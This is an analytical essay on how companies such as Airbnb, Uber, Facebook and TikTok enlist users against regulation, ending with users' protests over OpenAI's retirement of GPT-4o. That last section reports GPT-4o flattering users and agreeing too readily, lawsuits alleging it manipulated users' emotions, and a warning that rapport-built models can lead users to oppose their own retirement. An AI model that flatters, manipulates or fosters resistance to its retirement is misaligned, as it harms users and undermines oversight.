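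These are shares of listings rather than hosts. Each listing in the top row belongs to a different host, while most hosts in the bottom row have at least two, so hosts with a single listing are probably the majority. Airbnb could fairly say that the people it sent to hearings resembled many of its hosts, but hosts like them accounted for a much smaller share of its income. Yates cites an estimate that home sharing brought in 12.5% of revenue. In New York, the top 10% of hosts earned 48% of the money, or $318 million in a year, according to research by David Wachsmuth that CityLab (2018) reported. The hotel workers' union, which wanted Airbnb restricted, paid for part of that research.

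### Clubs that disagreed, and staff who defended them

Some hosts who shared their own homes wanted tougher rules for professional landlords, and organizers could not always keep them quiet. At one city council meeting, a host brought by a club claimed to do everything by the book, "unlike these people who own fifteen properties." An official might have thought that distinction worth writing into law, but it threatened a large part of Airbnb's revenue, and staff treated such remarks as mishaps. Usually someone more senior spoke to the host. One organizer in the Midwest cut ties with a club that had "flipped," ending the company's support for it. Hosts also complained in private about Airbnb's refusal to share data with cities. When Yates asked an organizer in central Europe whether organized hosts had ever won anything from the company itself, the organizer replied, "I don't think so, actually."

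In *Political organizing and narrative framing in the sharing economy*, Stabrowski (2022) studied the clubs from the hosts' side during nearly two years of ethnographic research in New York. He found that hosts used the clubs to learn how to host and to argue with one another and with the company about what home sharing should be. He concluded that the clubs were not merely "top-down transmission belts" for Airbnb's lobbying, but left open whether clubs with so much internal tension could be an effective way to change regulation.

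The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because hosts could enjoy a potluck that was also useful to Airbnb. Yates's interviewees could describe what the company paid for and how it judged its organizers, while Stabrowski could see what hosts gained from attending. One of Yates's interviewees, an organizer who had worked in Latin America, encouraged hosts to socialize when no vote was near, partly because they would be more likely to act later if they had "a community to protect."

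Some former staff defended the work, and one thought it noble. They argued that a hearing full of hosts is at least public, whereas lobbyists meet officials in private. Yates replies that Airbnb kept up its private lobbying too, and he found no evidence that clubs reduce it. A more convincing defense is that a host who has learned how a city council works keeps that knowledge and can use it against Airbnb. Several of the San Francisco hosts who spoke to Splinter had never been very political before the campaign and wanted to do more afterward. Still, the company chose whom to train, and tenants who opposed it had to find training elsewhere. About a quarter of Yates's interviewees condemned the practice outright, and one called it "weaponizing people's emotions" for financial gain.

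Most of the former staff agreed that organizing hosts into clubs worked, citing bills that had died or come out milder than expected, but they admitted that they could not measure how much the clubs had contributed. They also had reasons to rate their influence highly, because Airbnb judged organizers by their success with legislation and some former staff listed such victories on their professional profiles.

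### What happened to the rules

Airbnb's victory in San Francisco held off tighter regulation for about three years. In 2018 the city introduced registration rules that were more effective than its first attempt, and the number of active listings fell sharply. Researchers whom Yates quotes found little effect on commercial operators, so the decline seems to have mostly affected smaller hosts, the kind the clubs had put forward.

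Airbnb did worse in New York, where it had been organizing hosts for about as long. The City Council passed Local Law 18 by a wide margin in 2022, after years of pressure from tenants and hotel workers, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* (2025). Since September 2023, hosts have had to register with the city, be home during a guest's stay and take no more than two guests. The Real Deal (2024) reported that Airbnb's listings in the city dropped by about 90%.

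Airbnb kept organizing support for changing New York City's short-term rental law. In November 2024, Council member Farah Louis introduced a bill that would have let registered owners of one- and two-family houses rent out their homes while away and host up to four guests. RHOAR, a homeowners' group backed by Airbnb, supported the bill, according to CBS News' *New NYC legislation could bring back some short-term rentals*. Airbnb's *Two years later, momentum grows to reform NYC's short-term rental rules* described a wider coalition of more than a dozen community organizations, homeowners and small businesses, including two local NAACP branches. The company argued that the law had failed, citing increases of 8.1% in rents and 12.6% in hotel prices after it took effect. The rent increase is weak evidence of failure, because rents might have risen faster without the law.

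The company also spent nearly $4 million on the 2025 city elections, The Real Deal (2025) reported. But the hotel workers' union had been campaigning for about fifteen years, and its members believed their jobs were at stake, just as hosts believed their income was at stake. Tenant groups joined the union's campaign. On December 18, 2025, the Airbnb-backed bill failed to make the agenda for the Council's last meeting of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies* (2025). The Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Commends City Council Vote Rejecting Airbnb Bills* (2025) credited the Council's housing committee with stopping it and a related bill.

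The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has been no more receptive. In March 2026 he and the Council's leaders refused to lift the limits for the soccer World Cup (Lans, *New York City rejects bid to lift Airbnb restrictions*, 2026). Council member Mercedes Narcisse tried again on April 30 with a bill for one- and two-family houses (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 879*, 2026), which went to committee. By September a little over 3,500 hosts had registered with the city (City Limits, *Short-Term Rental Registrations Surpass 3,500 for First Time Since City Overhaul*, 2026). New York had about 50,000 Airbnb listings in early 2021. Hosts and listings are different measures, but the gap suggests that few people in the city still have legal hosting income to defend.

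On November 30, 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed on X that New Yorkers be free to rent out their primary homes if their leases allow it, and said he would love to meet with the mayor. City Hall answered that it was not seeking to change the rules, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026).

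## When does mobilizing users work, and when does it backfire?

Uber's fights in New York and Airbnb's work with hosts are individual cases, which are easy to explain after the fact. The best evidence from many cases is in *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025), which follows the ride-hailing industry through all fifty US state legislatures from 2012 to 2019. States where Uber mobilized its riders were more likely to legalize ride-hailing, but they also passed stricter rules to protect passengers.

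### Fifty states over eight years

Wen and colleagues used 400 observations, each covering one state in one year. They counted a state as having legalized ride-hailing once its legislature first passed a law allowing it. From then on, they scored the state's strictness by how many of four requirements it had adopted: fingerprint checks on drivers, an extra commercial license, yearly vehicle inspections by a third party, and more insurance than the industry had accepted in a 2015 compromise with insurers. Taxi companies wanted all four, and the ride-hailing companies opposed them. By 2019, 49 states had legalized ride-hailing. Fourteen states required the inspections, ten the extra license, ten the higher insurance, and five the fingerprint checks.

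To measure mobilization, Wen and colleagues scored a state 1 in any year when ride-hailing companies asked users to sign an online petition to the state government for legalization, and 0 in other years. About a tenth of the observations scored 1, and Uber ran all of these campaigns. Campaigns aimed at cities, like the one in New York, did not count. For comparison, the researchers also measured what share of each state's registered lobbyists worked for ride-hailing companies.

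For legalization they used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to study how soon an event happens. It multiplies a baseline rate of legalization by *e*^β for each one-unit increase in a factor, where β is the factor's estimated coefficient. The coefficient for mobilization was 1.555, and *e*^1.555 is about 4.7, so the estimated rate of legalization was nearly five times as high with a campaign as without one. For strictness they used a Poisson model, which suits counts and also multiplies by *e*^β. The mobilization coefficient in that model was 0.563, which means a campaign was associated with about 75% more of the four requirements. Both models adjusted for taxi protests and lobbying, local bans, party control, population, income and what neighboring states had done.

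The 75% difference amounts to little more than half a requirement per state, because the 49 states had adopted only 39 of these requirements in total, or 0.8 each on average. The direction of the difference is more interesting than its size, because lobbying was associated with the opposite. When the companies' share of lobbyists was one standard deviation higher, the chance of legalization was almost 50% higher and regulation was about 20% less strict.

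Wen and colleagues propose that mobilization helps a company on issues where it and the public want the same thing, and hurts it where they don't. Uber and its riders both wanted the service to be legal. But riders also wanted to be safe, and in a 2016 survey 76% of ride-hailing users called consumer insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification plates essential. Uber had been telling legislators that strict insurance rules would raise prices and protect taxis. A legislator who hears from thousands of riders sees that they are paying attention and may try to please them on safety as well as legalization. Lobbyists, by contrast, can ask for both legalization and light rules without involving riders.

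Some further tests support this account. Mobilization was more strongly linked to both outcomes in states where the two parties held similar numbers of seats, although the estimate for strictness was imprecise. This is what one would expect if legislators were worried about the next election. Where the press had reported more assaults, crashes and other safety problems involving Uber or Lyft, mobilization was less strongly linked to legalization and more strongly linked to strict rules. Wen and colleagues think it unlikely that Uber simply accepted tough rules in exchange for legalization, because mobilization also predicted rules that states passed afterward.

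In 54% of the campaigns, riders could edit the message before sending it. Campaigns with and without editable messages were both associated with legalization, but only those with editable messages were clearly associated with stricter rules. Riders may have asked for things Uber didn't want, which Wen and colleagues call "going rogue," but this is a guess because the researchers could not see what riders wrote. The difference between the two types of campaign could also be due to chance.

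### What the state study cannot prove

Uber may have called on riders in states where it expected a hard fight, and those states might have written strict rules anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this using protests by Airbnb hosts, which tended to happen in the same places but concerned different bills. They used the protests to predict where Uber would mobilize, then controlled for the part of Uber's choices that the prediction missed, to account for hidden reasons behind those choices. This works only if Airbnb protests have no other connection to ride-hailing laws, which is doubtful because a state with large cities and an active legislature could easily have both Airbnb protests and strict rules for Uber. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and make no causal claim.

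Timing may be a bigger problem for the result on legalization. A company has most reason to launch a petition when the legislature is already considering a bill, which is also when a law is most likely to pass. Petitions and legalization would therefore be correlated even if no legislator looked at the petitions. The sample reported for the legalization model also includes all 400 observations, even those from years after a state had legalized ride-hailing. A model of this kind would normally drop a state once it had legalized. The estimate of nearly five times is therefore a poor measure of a petition's effect.

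The link between Uber's campaigns and strict rules is harder to explain away. Uber's lobbyists were not concentrated in strict states, as they should have been if the company had merely fought hardest where strict rules were coming anyway. Uber seems to have changed its approach, since its state campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply while its number of lobbyists kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the company had learned the drawbacks of mobilizing riders. But many states had legalized ride-hailing by then, so Uber also had fewer fights left that called for riders' help.

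### Experiments on legislators

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researcher decides which legislators hear from the public. Daniel Bergan, who studies communication at Michigan State University, has run two. In New Hampshire, he worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the education advocacy group 50CAN, describes how he randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or control group. The coalition's software then directed supporters' emails only to the treatment group. Bergan estimates in *Ask the expert* (2023) that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

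It took very few emails to produce this effect. *Writing your representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the average at three per legislator and notes that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

The other experiment, in Michigan in 2011, used phone calls about a bill that would require public schools to adopt a policy against bullying. Bergan and Cole (*Call Your Legislator*, 2014) grouped the state's 148 legislators by party, chamber, past votes and similar characteristics to make the treatment groups comparable. They then randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A political consulting firm phoned constituents on behalf of a nonprofit health group, described the bill, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote for it. If they agreed, the firm connected them immediately.

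Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, but more calls made no further difference. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from the public so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough to influence their votes.

Uber used almost the same technique when it phoned its New York riders in 2018, but it lost. Bergan's caveats help explain the difference. He expects smaller effects on prominent and polarizing issues, and bullying had received little press coverage and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. New York's council members, however, had been arguing about Uber for years. A few messages are even less likely to sway members of Congress, who typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to the essay.

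Each experiment also covered a single bill, and in both a nonprofit was asking for a public health or safety measure. The experiments are good evidence that contact from constituents can change votes, but neither tested what happens when a company that stands to gain prompts its customers to contact their legislators.

### Why officials may discount a company's campaign

Legislators learn something from a letter partly because it takes effort to write. Someone who spends an evening on one probably cares about the issue and may remember it at the next election. If an app reduces the work to two taps, legislators learn much less about the sender. The political scientist John Cluverius makes this argument in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*. Ten thousand emails are now about as easy to produce as a hundred, so legislators can infer little from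 the number. When Cluverius surveyed state legislators, he found that more messages had no effect on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones.

This seems to conflict with the Michigan result, since bullying was not a prominent issue either. But Bergan and Cole compared some calls with none, and each caller had to speak to the legislator's office, whereas Cluverius studied how legislators interpret a growing volume of mail. A few calls about an obscure bill suggest that somebody cares about it, while a sudden surge suggests an organized campaign.

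Staff in Congress report a similar attitude. In the Congressional Management Foundation's survey *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, 44% said that individually written letters would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 3% for identical form letters. Form emails make up at least 66% of incoming messages, by staff estimates in *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* explains that the staff who answer this mail have little reason to pass it on to colleagues who work on policy. All this evidence is self-reported, and staff may like to think that form letters don't sway them.

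Officials also readily discount people who disagree with them. Bergan and two colleagues asked local officials to judge the writer of an imaginary email about the minimum wage. When the writer disagreed with them, officials thought the writer was less sincere and understood the issue less well, and they were more likely to suspect a form letter. They thought writers who cited a study were better informed. An official who opposes a company therefore has a convenient reason to ignore its users if their emails repeat wording supplied by its app.

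The company's involvement can cause further damage, particularly if the public discovers it late. When the communication researchers Lock and Seele gave people descriptions of lobbying campaigns, they considered an astroturfing organization barely trustworthy or authentic. A company can avoid this by being open about its role, as Uber was with its riders. But the more openly it runs the campaign, the more easily officials can treat the messages as the company's own.

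Arranged contact can still have value, since the nonprofits Bergan studied arranged theirs too. Messages in users' own words are more persuasive, but if Wen and colleagues are right about "going rogue," they are also the most likely to ask for rules the company dislikes.

### Free Basics and Proposition 22

Facebook made it easy for people in India to support Free Basics. They could send a prepared message to the telecommunications regulator, TRAI, by clicking a button, or by calling a number and hanging up before anyone answered. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) reports about 2.4 million comments, most of them template responses, while Facebook put the number at 16 million.

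But the regulator had asked more generally whether network operators could charge different prices for different online content. Facebook's messages mostly expressed support for Free Basics without answering that question. The Hindu reported that of the first 1.83 million comments, more than 1.4 million were templates supporting Free Basics. Another 381,000 were templates sent through the website of Save the Internet, which opposed the plan, but these addressed the regulator's questions. The regulator planned to write back to Facebook's supporters and ask for their views on pricing. Facebook lost, although its side had sent nearly four times as many messages.

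The number of supporters mattered much more in California in November 2020, because voters decided the issue themselves. A state law passed the year before would have made many app-based drivers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies sponsored Proposition 22 to keep their drivers independent contractors, with some new benefits. They promoted it to riders and drivers inside their apps, and in the weeks before the vote Uber threatened to pull out of the state, as Good Authority noted. The companies spent more than $200 million, roughly ten times as much as the unions and other opponents. About 59% of voters approved the measure.

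The campaign included so much advertising that nobody can say how many votes the apps contributed. In an interview with Good Authority before the election, Kathleen Thelen argued that weak unions and low prices make it easy for companies to draw American consumers into an alliance against workers. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) had already observed in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that Uber often mobilized drivers along with customers in city and state politics, but that drivers gained less from it. For drivers, supporting Proposition 22 meant backing a company that was trying to avoid employing them, but many of them did want to stay independent.

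### TikTok and the smokers

In March 2024, TikTok asked its users to phone Congress about the bill to force a sale, a request as simple as Uber's in 2015. The company claimed 170 million American users, and calls overwhelmed some offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on the day the messages went out. The full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later, and President Biden signed a version of it in April.

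Wen and colleagues quote press coverage from that week saying the campaign seemed to be backfiring because callers "did not have a clear idea of either who or why they are calling." Some callers were also too young to vote. The bill's supporters worried that a company under Chinese control could influence American politics through its app, and TikTok had just used the app to get thousands of Americans to call Congress. But the bill already had bipartisan and White House support, so the committee would probably have approved it without the calls. The calls clearly failed to stop the bill, but there is less reason to think they won it many votes.

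TikTok's users kept the app in the end. President Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him among young voters, repeatedly postponed enforcement after taking office in January 2025, and a joint venture took over the American business a year later. TikTok's popularity had not swayed Congress, but it may have helped the company with Trump, who saw its users as his supporters.

Tobacco companies tried to organize their customers long before apps existed. From the late 1980s R.J. Reynolds supported local smokers' rights groups, and in 1993 Philip Morris helped found the National Smokers Alliance, which claimed three million members within a few years. The companies wanted smokers to oppose cigarette taxes and bans on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. Smokers wrote to officials, signed petitions and spoke at hearings. The groups may have delayed some laws, but they did not stop smoking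 bans from spreading. In 1994 California voters rejected, by about 71% to 29%, a measure sponsored by Philip Morris to replace local smoking rules with weaker statewide ones. The state's ban on smoking in bars took effect in 1998 and survived the Alliance's campaign against it.

Smokers were less than ideal recruits against smoking bans, even though they depended on the product more than any rider depends on Uber. Most American smokers said in surveys that they wanted to quit, and many resented the companies that had sold them cigarettes. They were also only about a quarter of adults, and they could still smoke outside under the bans. Tobacco companies also sought help from businesses that served smokers, such as bars and restaurants, but Wen and colleagues point out that this risked bringing in people who worried about what the smoke was doing to their own health.

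Smokers show that people can find it very hard to give up a product and still not want to defend the company that makes it.

### Five conditions, and cases that don't fit them

These campaigns suggest that five conditions favor the company: users face a visible and immediate loss, there are many of them, they can act easily, the decision-maker answers to them, and the other side has no strong story of its own. The table applies these conditions to the four campaigns and to Uber's two fights in New York.

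| Campaign | Visible, immediate loss | Broad user base | Easy action | Decision-maker answers to users | No strong opposing story | Company got what it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, New York, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uber, New York, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Free Basics | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proposition 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
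| TikTok, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Smokers' rights groups | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly no |

Some of these entries are debatable, and with five conditions and only six campaigns, other lists of conditions could fit about as well. The table is most useful for showing which conditions do little to separate the wins from the losses. Nearly every company, including most of those that lost, had a broad user base and made it easy for users to act.

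A visible loss gives users a reason to act. The Free Basics campaign lacked one, because most of the Facebook users who sent messages were already online and would lose nothing if the regulator said no. The loss doesn't have to be certain, since Uber won in 2015 with a disputed prediction of 25-minute waits. But Congress voted against TikTok's users even though they stood to lose the whole app. In Bergan's experiments, legislators responded to people who faced no loss of a service. A threatened loss seems to matter mainly for getting enough people to take part, which doesn't guarantee that officials will agree with them.

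The experiments also suggest that a company doesn't always need a large user base. Three emails were enough to matter in New Hampshire, and most of Airbnb's clubs had only a few members. Wen and colleagues found that the number of signatures on Uber's petitions predicted neither legalization nor how strict the rules were, although they had to piece the counts together from archived web pages and news reports. Large numbers are most useful when users vote on the question directly, as in California, or when officials think many of them will vote on it later. On an obscure bill, a few people who care may be just as effective.

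Free Basics most clearly shows the drawback of making it easy for users to act. Facebook made its messages so easy to send that the regulator learned almost nothing from them. Airbnb instead asked a great deal of a few hosts, and most of its former staff thought this had worked. Making action easy suits a company that needs a crowd within days, but a company with months may do better to ask more of fewer people.

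The fourth condition fits India well because the regulator there was appointed. It wanted answers to its questions and did not need Facebook users' votes. The condition fits Virginia less well, since the state backed down after Uber's customers wrote to an unelected official. But the order to back down came from a transportation secretary who worked for an elected governor. Appointed officials may be easy to pressure if someone above them has to win elections.

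A strong opposing story badly hurt Uber in Denmark and in New York in 2018, the tobacco companies, and TikTok. In each case it gave people a reason to support regulation that was unrelated to whether users liked the product. Proposition 22 is the exception. Its opponents could say that some of California's best-known companies were trying to deny basic protections to their own workers, an argument that had persuaded the state's legislators a year earlier. But the companies had far more money to reach voters, and they could point to drivers who wanted to remain independent, whereas Uber's drivers in New York had opposed the company in 2018.

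## What did ChatGPT users do when OpenAI retired GPT-4o?

ChatGPT users have twice protested the loss of GPT-4o, a model many of them had grown attached to. OpenAI restored the model within days in August 2025 but went ahead with the retirement in February 2026. OpenAI did not ask for either protest. Users organized against the company on their own, and some asked government officials to intervene.

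### Two retirements in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. People could interrupt the model aloud, and it laughed at their jokes. On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her," the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice (量子位 [QbitAI], a Chinese technology outlet, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

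On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Old conversations continued with the closest version of GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had switched models without a notice period (Willison (2025)).

Users filled a question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints. Some thought GPT-5 was less capable, and others said they had lost a friend. Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and paying users got GPT-4o back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

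In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. OpenAI considered this a safety measure, but it affected the conversations that attached users valued most. One petition against the switching, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, collected 513 signatures. A case file from the protesters, #Keep4o Community (2026), quotes Altman as saying in late October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and would give plenty of notice if that changed.

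On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Viewers posted thousands of messages about the model in the chat during a live podcast with Altman on February 6. He did not discuss the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more." OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on schedule. On February 28, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with signs and hundreds of paper cranes.

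### OpenAI's reasons

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth." It added that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that retiring the old ones would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

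Protesters disputed the 0.1% figure. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objected that OpenAI had counted roughly 800 million people, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. A petition called *Save GPT-4o* added that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand. Even if the figure is accurate, these objections make it a poor measure of demand. OpenAI gave no figure for paying subscribers, the only people who could choose GPT-4o. The number of users the percentage represents is also uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while 0.1% of the protesters' 800 million would be 800,000.

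OpenAI's announcement did not give safety as a reason for the retirement, although the company had many safety concerns about GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even about plainly dangerous decisions. It had also described GPT-5 as an improvement because the newer model reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." Several families sued the company starting in August, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. That month a member of OpenAI's technical staff, known online as roon, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon.

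The protests added to the worry. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper that tested users' claims about the model's empathy, cites one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead people to oppose its retirement. Protesters found this insulting. Many described GPT-4o as an aid for autism or another disability, and they argued in a press release that OpenAI had marketed the model as a companion and then treated people who used it that way as unwell.

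### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories from what users had written, and marked each post for all ten. About 13% of the posts showed practical dependence on the model, such as a creative business that relied on it. About 27% showed emotional attachment, and 6% showed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

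Emotional attachment was probably more common than these shares suggest. Only 55 posts, or 4%, mentioned productivity or automated tasks, so most of the 13% must come from a category for people who felt that the model understood and valued them. That sounds more like attachment than practical need. A third of all posts treated GPT-4o as more than a tool. Under the study's own definitions, this is a sign of dependence on a relationship, but the 27% leaves out some of those posts.

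Lai argues that individual complaints became a collective protest because users lost a choice, not because of either kind of dependence. To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described losing a choice, from "suddenly changed" to "forced", and to find claims about rights, consent or a voice in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made such claims, compared with 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The share was 51.6% among posts with the most coercive language, but there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief and betrayal had no clear link to the loss of choice.

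Lai connects this to reactance, the tendency to resist more strongly when someone openly takes a freedom away. The explanation is plausible, but the test is weak. A phrase like "removed without consent" counts as coercion, and the word "consent" counts as a rights claim, so a single phrase could make a post score on both lists. The lists also missed about nine in ten of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. The study's accuracy figures imply that those readers saw a loss of choice in roughly 45% of all posts. Users clearly minded losing the choice, but it is less certain that this led them to talk about rights.

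The sample is also small and uneven. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and the sample leaves out people who missed GPT-4o without posting about it on X, or who posted in another language. Everyone in it was already posting under the #keep4o hashtag, so the study cannot show who was likely to join. Lai presents the results as associations only, but the movement announced that the study "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable, and that users deprived of choice were twice as likely to join the resistance.

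Wu's study covers both retirements, using 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Users cited trust or the continuity of a relationship in 37% of the posts that included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and users' rights in 29%. They wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46% of the posts that included a demand, and wanted continued access in 42%.

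These percentages depend heavily on how the posts are sorted. The protesters' May 2026 case file uses the same 61,846 posts and counts 4,951 that gave a trusted relationship as a reason, while Wu's paper counts 8,403 in a similar category. Wu has so far published only a preliminary check of the sorting, on 200 posts. The protesters also estimate in the case file that the movement produced more than a million posts in total.

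### From complaints to regulators

The campaign used many of the methods companies use to mobilize customers. Supporters circulated petitions, wrote form letters, and collected more than a thousand personal stories in an online library. The *EU/EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* gave subscribers in 29 European countries a letter they could use to demand that OpenAI restore GPT-4o or refund part of their fee, and to threaten to take the complaint to the European Consumer Centre. Uber and Airbnb supplied such material to protect themselves from regulators, whereas these users wrote their own and wanted regulators to act against the company.

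The main petition, on Change.org, had 21,900 signatures shortly after the February retirement, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Change.org's topic page, *4o*, later showed 23,689 supporters, and 量子位 found 23,930 signatures on October 11. Most people who signed therefore did so by the week after OpenAI retired the model.

The appeals to officials are harder to confirm. The press release of February 10 called on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the Senate's banking committee to investigate OpenAI. It emphasized a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that set a reply deadline of February 13, the day of the retirement. But Warren had asked about OpenAI's spending and the risk of a taxpayer bailout, not about GPT-4o. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, urged supporters to file disability complaints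 with the US Department of Justice, arguing that the model was assistive technology.

Duchesne and Xu (2025) addressed their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* to OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Both disclosed that they were active members of the movement. The report's cover names the intended recipients, but this is not evidence that either state requested or read the report. The protesters' case file cites the survey at length and mentions no reply from either state.

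According to the case file, the survey had 645 respondents, and 75% of users said their human relationships had improved while they had stable access to the model. The case file also compares the reported effect on mental health to that of antidepressants. The survey can't support that comparison because it relied on users' own ratings and had no comparison group, as a drug trial would. People who loved GPT-4o also had the most reason to respond. The survey is therefore better evidence of committed users' beliefs than of the model's effect on users in general.

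*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the written submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, include one from a group called Exybris that took up the #keep4o cause. The dialogue was open to contributions from outside organizations, such as IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from a human rights institute. The opening session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, mentioned about 1,600 written contributions, and the presence of one about #keep4o doesn't show that any government took an interest.

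The forum post used the submission to argue that Google should keep its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Someone replied that Google's feedback form would be a more direct way to reach the people making the decision.

All these appeals asked officials to restrain OpenAI. In Culpepper and Thelen's terms, the #keep4o protesters behaved less like loyal users of a platform than like customers of an electricity monopoly. Their press release called GPT-4o "a public utility." They might still side with an AI company if regulators tried to change how a model behaves. About a fifth of the posts with demands in Wu's study opposed such changes, including the safety measure that switched models during emotional conversations, though OpenAI had introduced that measure itself.

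### Why only the first protest won

The number of posts doesn't explain the different outcomes, because Wu found that posting reached its highest level in February, when the protest failed.

In August OpenAI had removed ChatGPT's default model without warning and replaced it with one that many people liked less. Users who needed GPT-4o for work, users who loved it and users who thought GPT-5 was worse all had a reason to complain at the same time. OpenAI could easily satisfy many of them by making GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and it didn't guarantee how long the model would stay available.

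That concession made the next protest harder to win. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, and paying users had to select it themselves. Even then, some of their messages went to another model. Usage was almost certain to fall, and Altman had said that the model's future would depend partly on usage. By February, many of the people who had complained in August had probably got used to the newer models, leaving a smaller group who cared a great deal.

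OpenAI had also dealt with some of the earlier complaints. It gave notice, though much less than the protesters thought Altman had promised, and it let users make the newer models warmer. A warmer setting did not replace GPT-4o for users who were attached to it, but the changes probably satisfied enough other users to keep the second protest from spreading. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, random factors change a model's personality with every training run, so the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character even if it wanted to.

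The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason not to reverse itself again, because keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT meant continuing to offer a model that grieving families blamed for serious harm. OpenAI has not said that the lawsuits affected its decision, so their influence is an inference from their timing.

The protesters had little leverage over OpenAI because, unlike riders who may vote out a city council member, they could only take their money elsewhere. The movement announced a "Global Cancellation Strike" for February 13, and some people posted screenshots of their canceled subscriptions, but nobody has published a reliable count of cancellations. Lai suggests that attached users have a weak position because they often believe their companion exists only in one company's model, so they stay and protest rather than leave and lose it. They had less reason to stay once OpenAI had removed GPT-4o,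 but by then the company had already accepted the risk of losing them.

The group was too small for OpenAI to worry about losing its business, but political pressure could have helped. The survey for the state attorneys general dates from December, but the appeal to the Federal Trade Commission came only three days before OpenAI retired the model, so even a sympathetic agency could hardly have opened an investigation.

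### From restoring the model to saving its weights

The protesters' demands have become more modest since February. In May they proposed that subscribers pay extra for an unchanging version of GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use to control costs, and asked OpenAI to reply within three weeks. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked the company to publish the March 2025 version's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers could then run it. The coalition argued that OpenAI's own safety assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and acting autonomously. That assessment does not address the concern about emotional dependence, and OpenAI could not withdraw the model again once others had copies. If OpenAI refused to publish the weights, the coalition wanted it to at least promise not to delete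 them.

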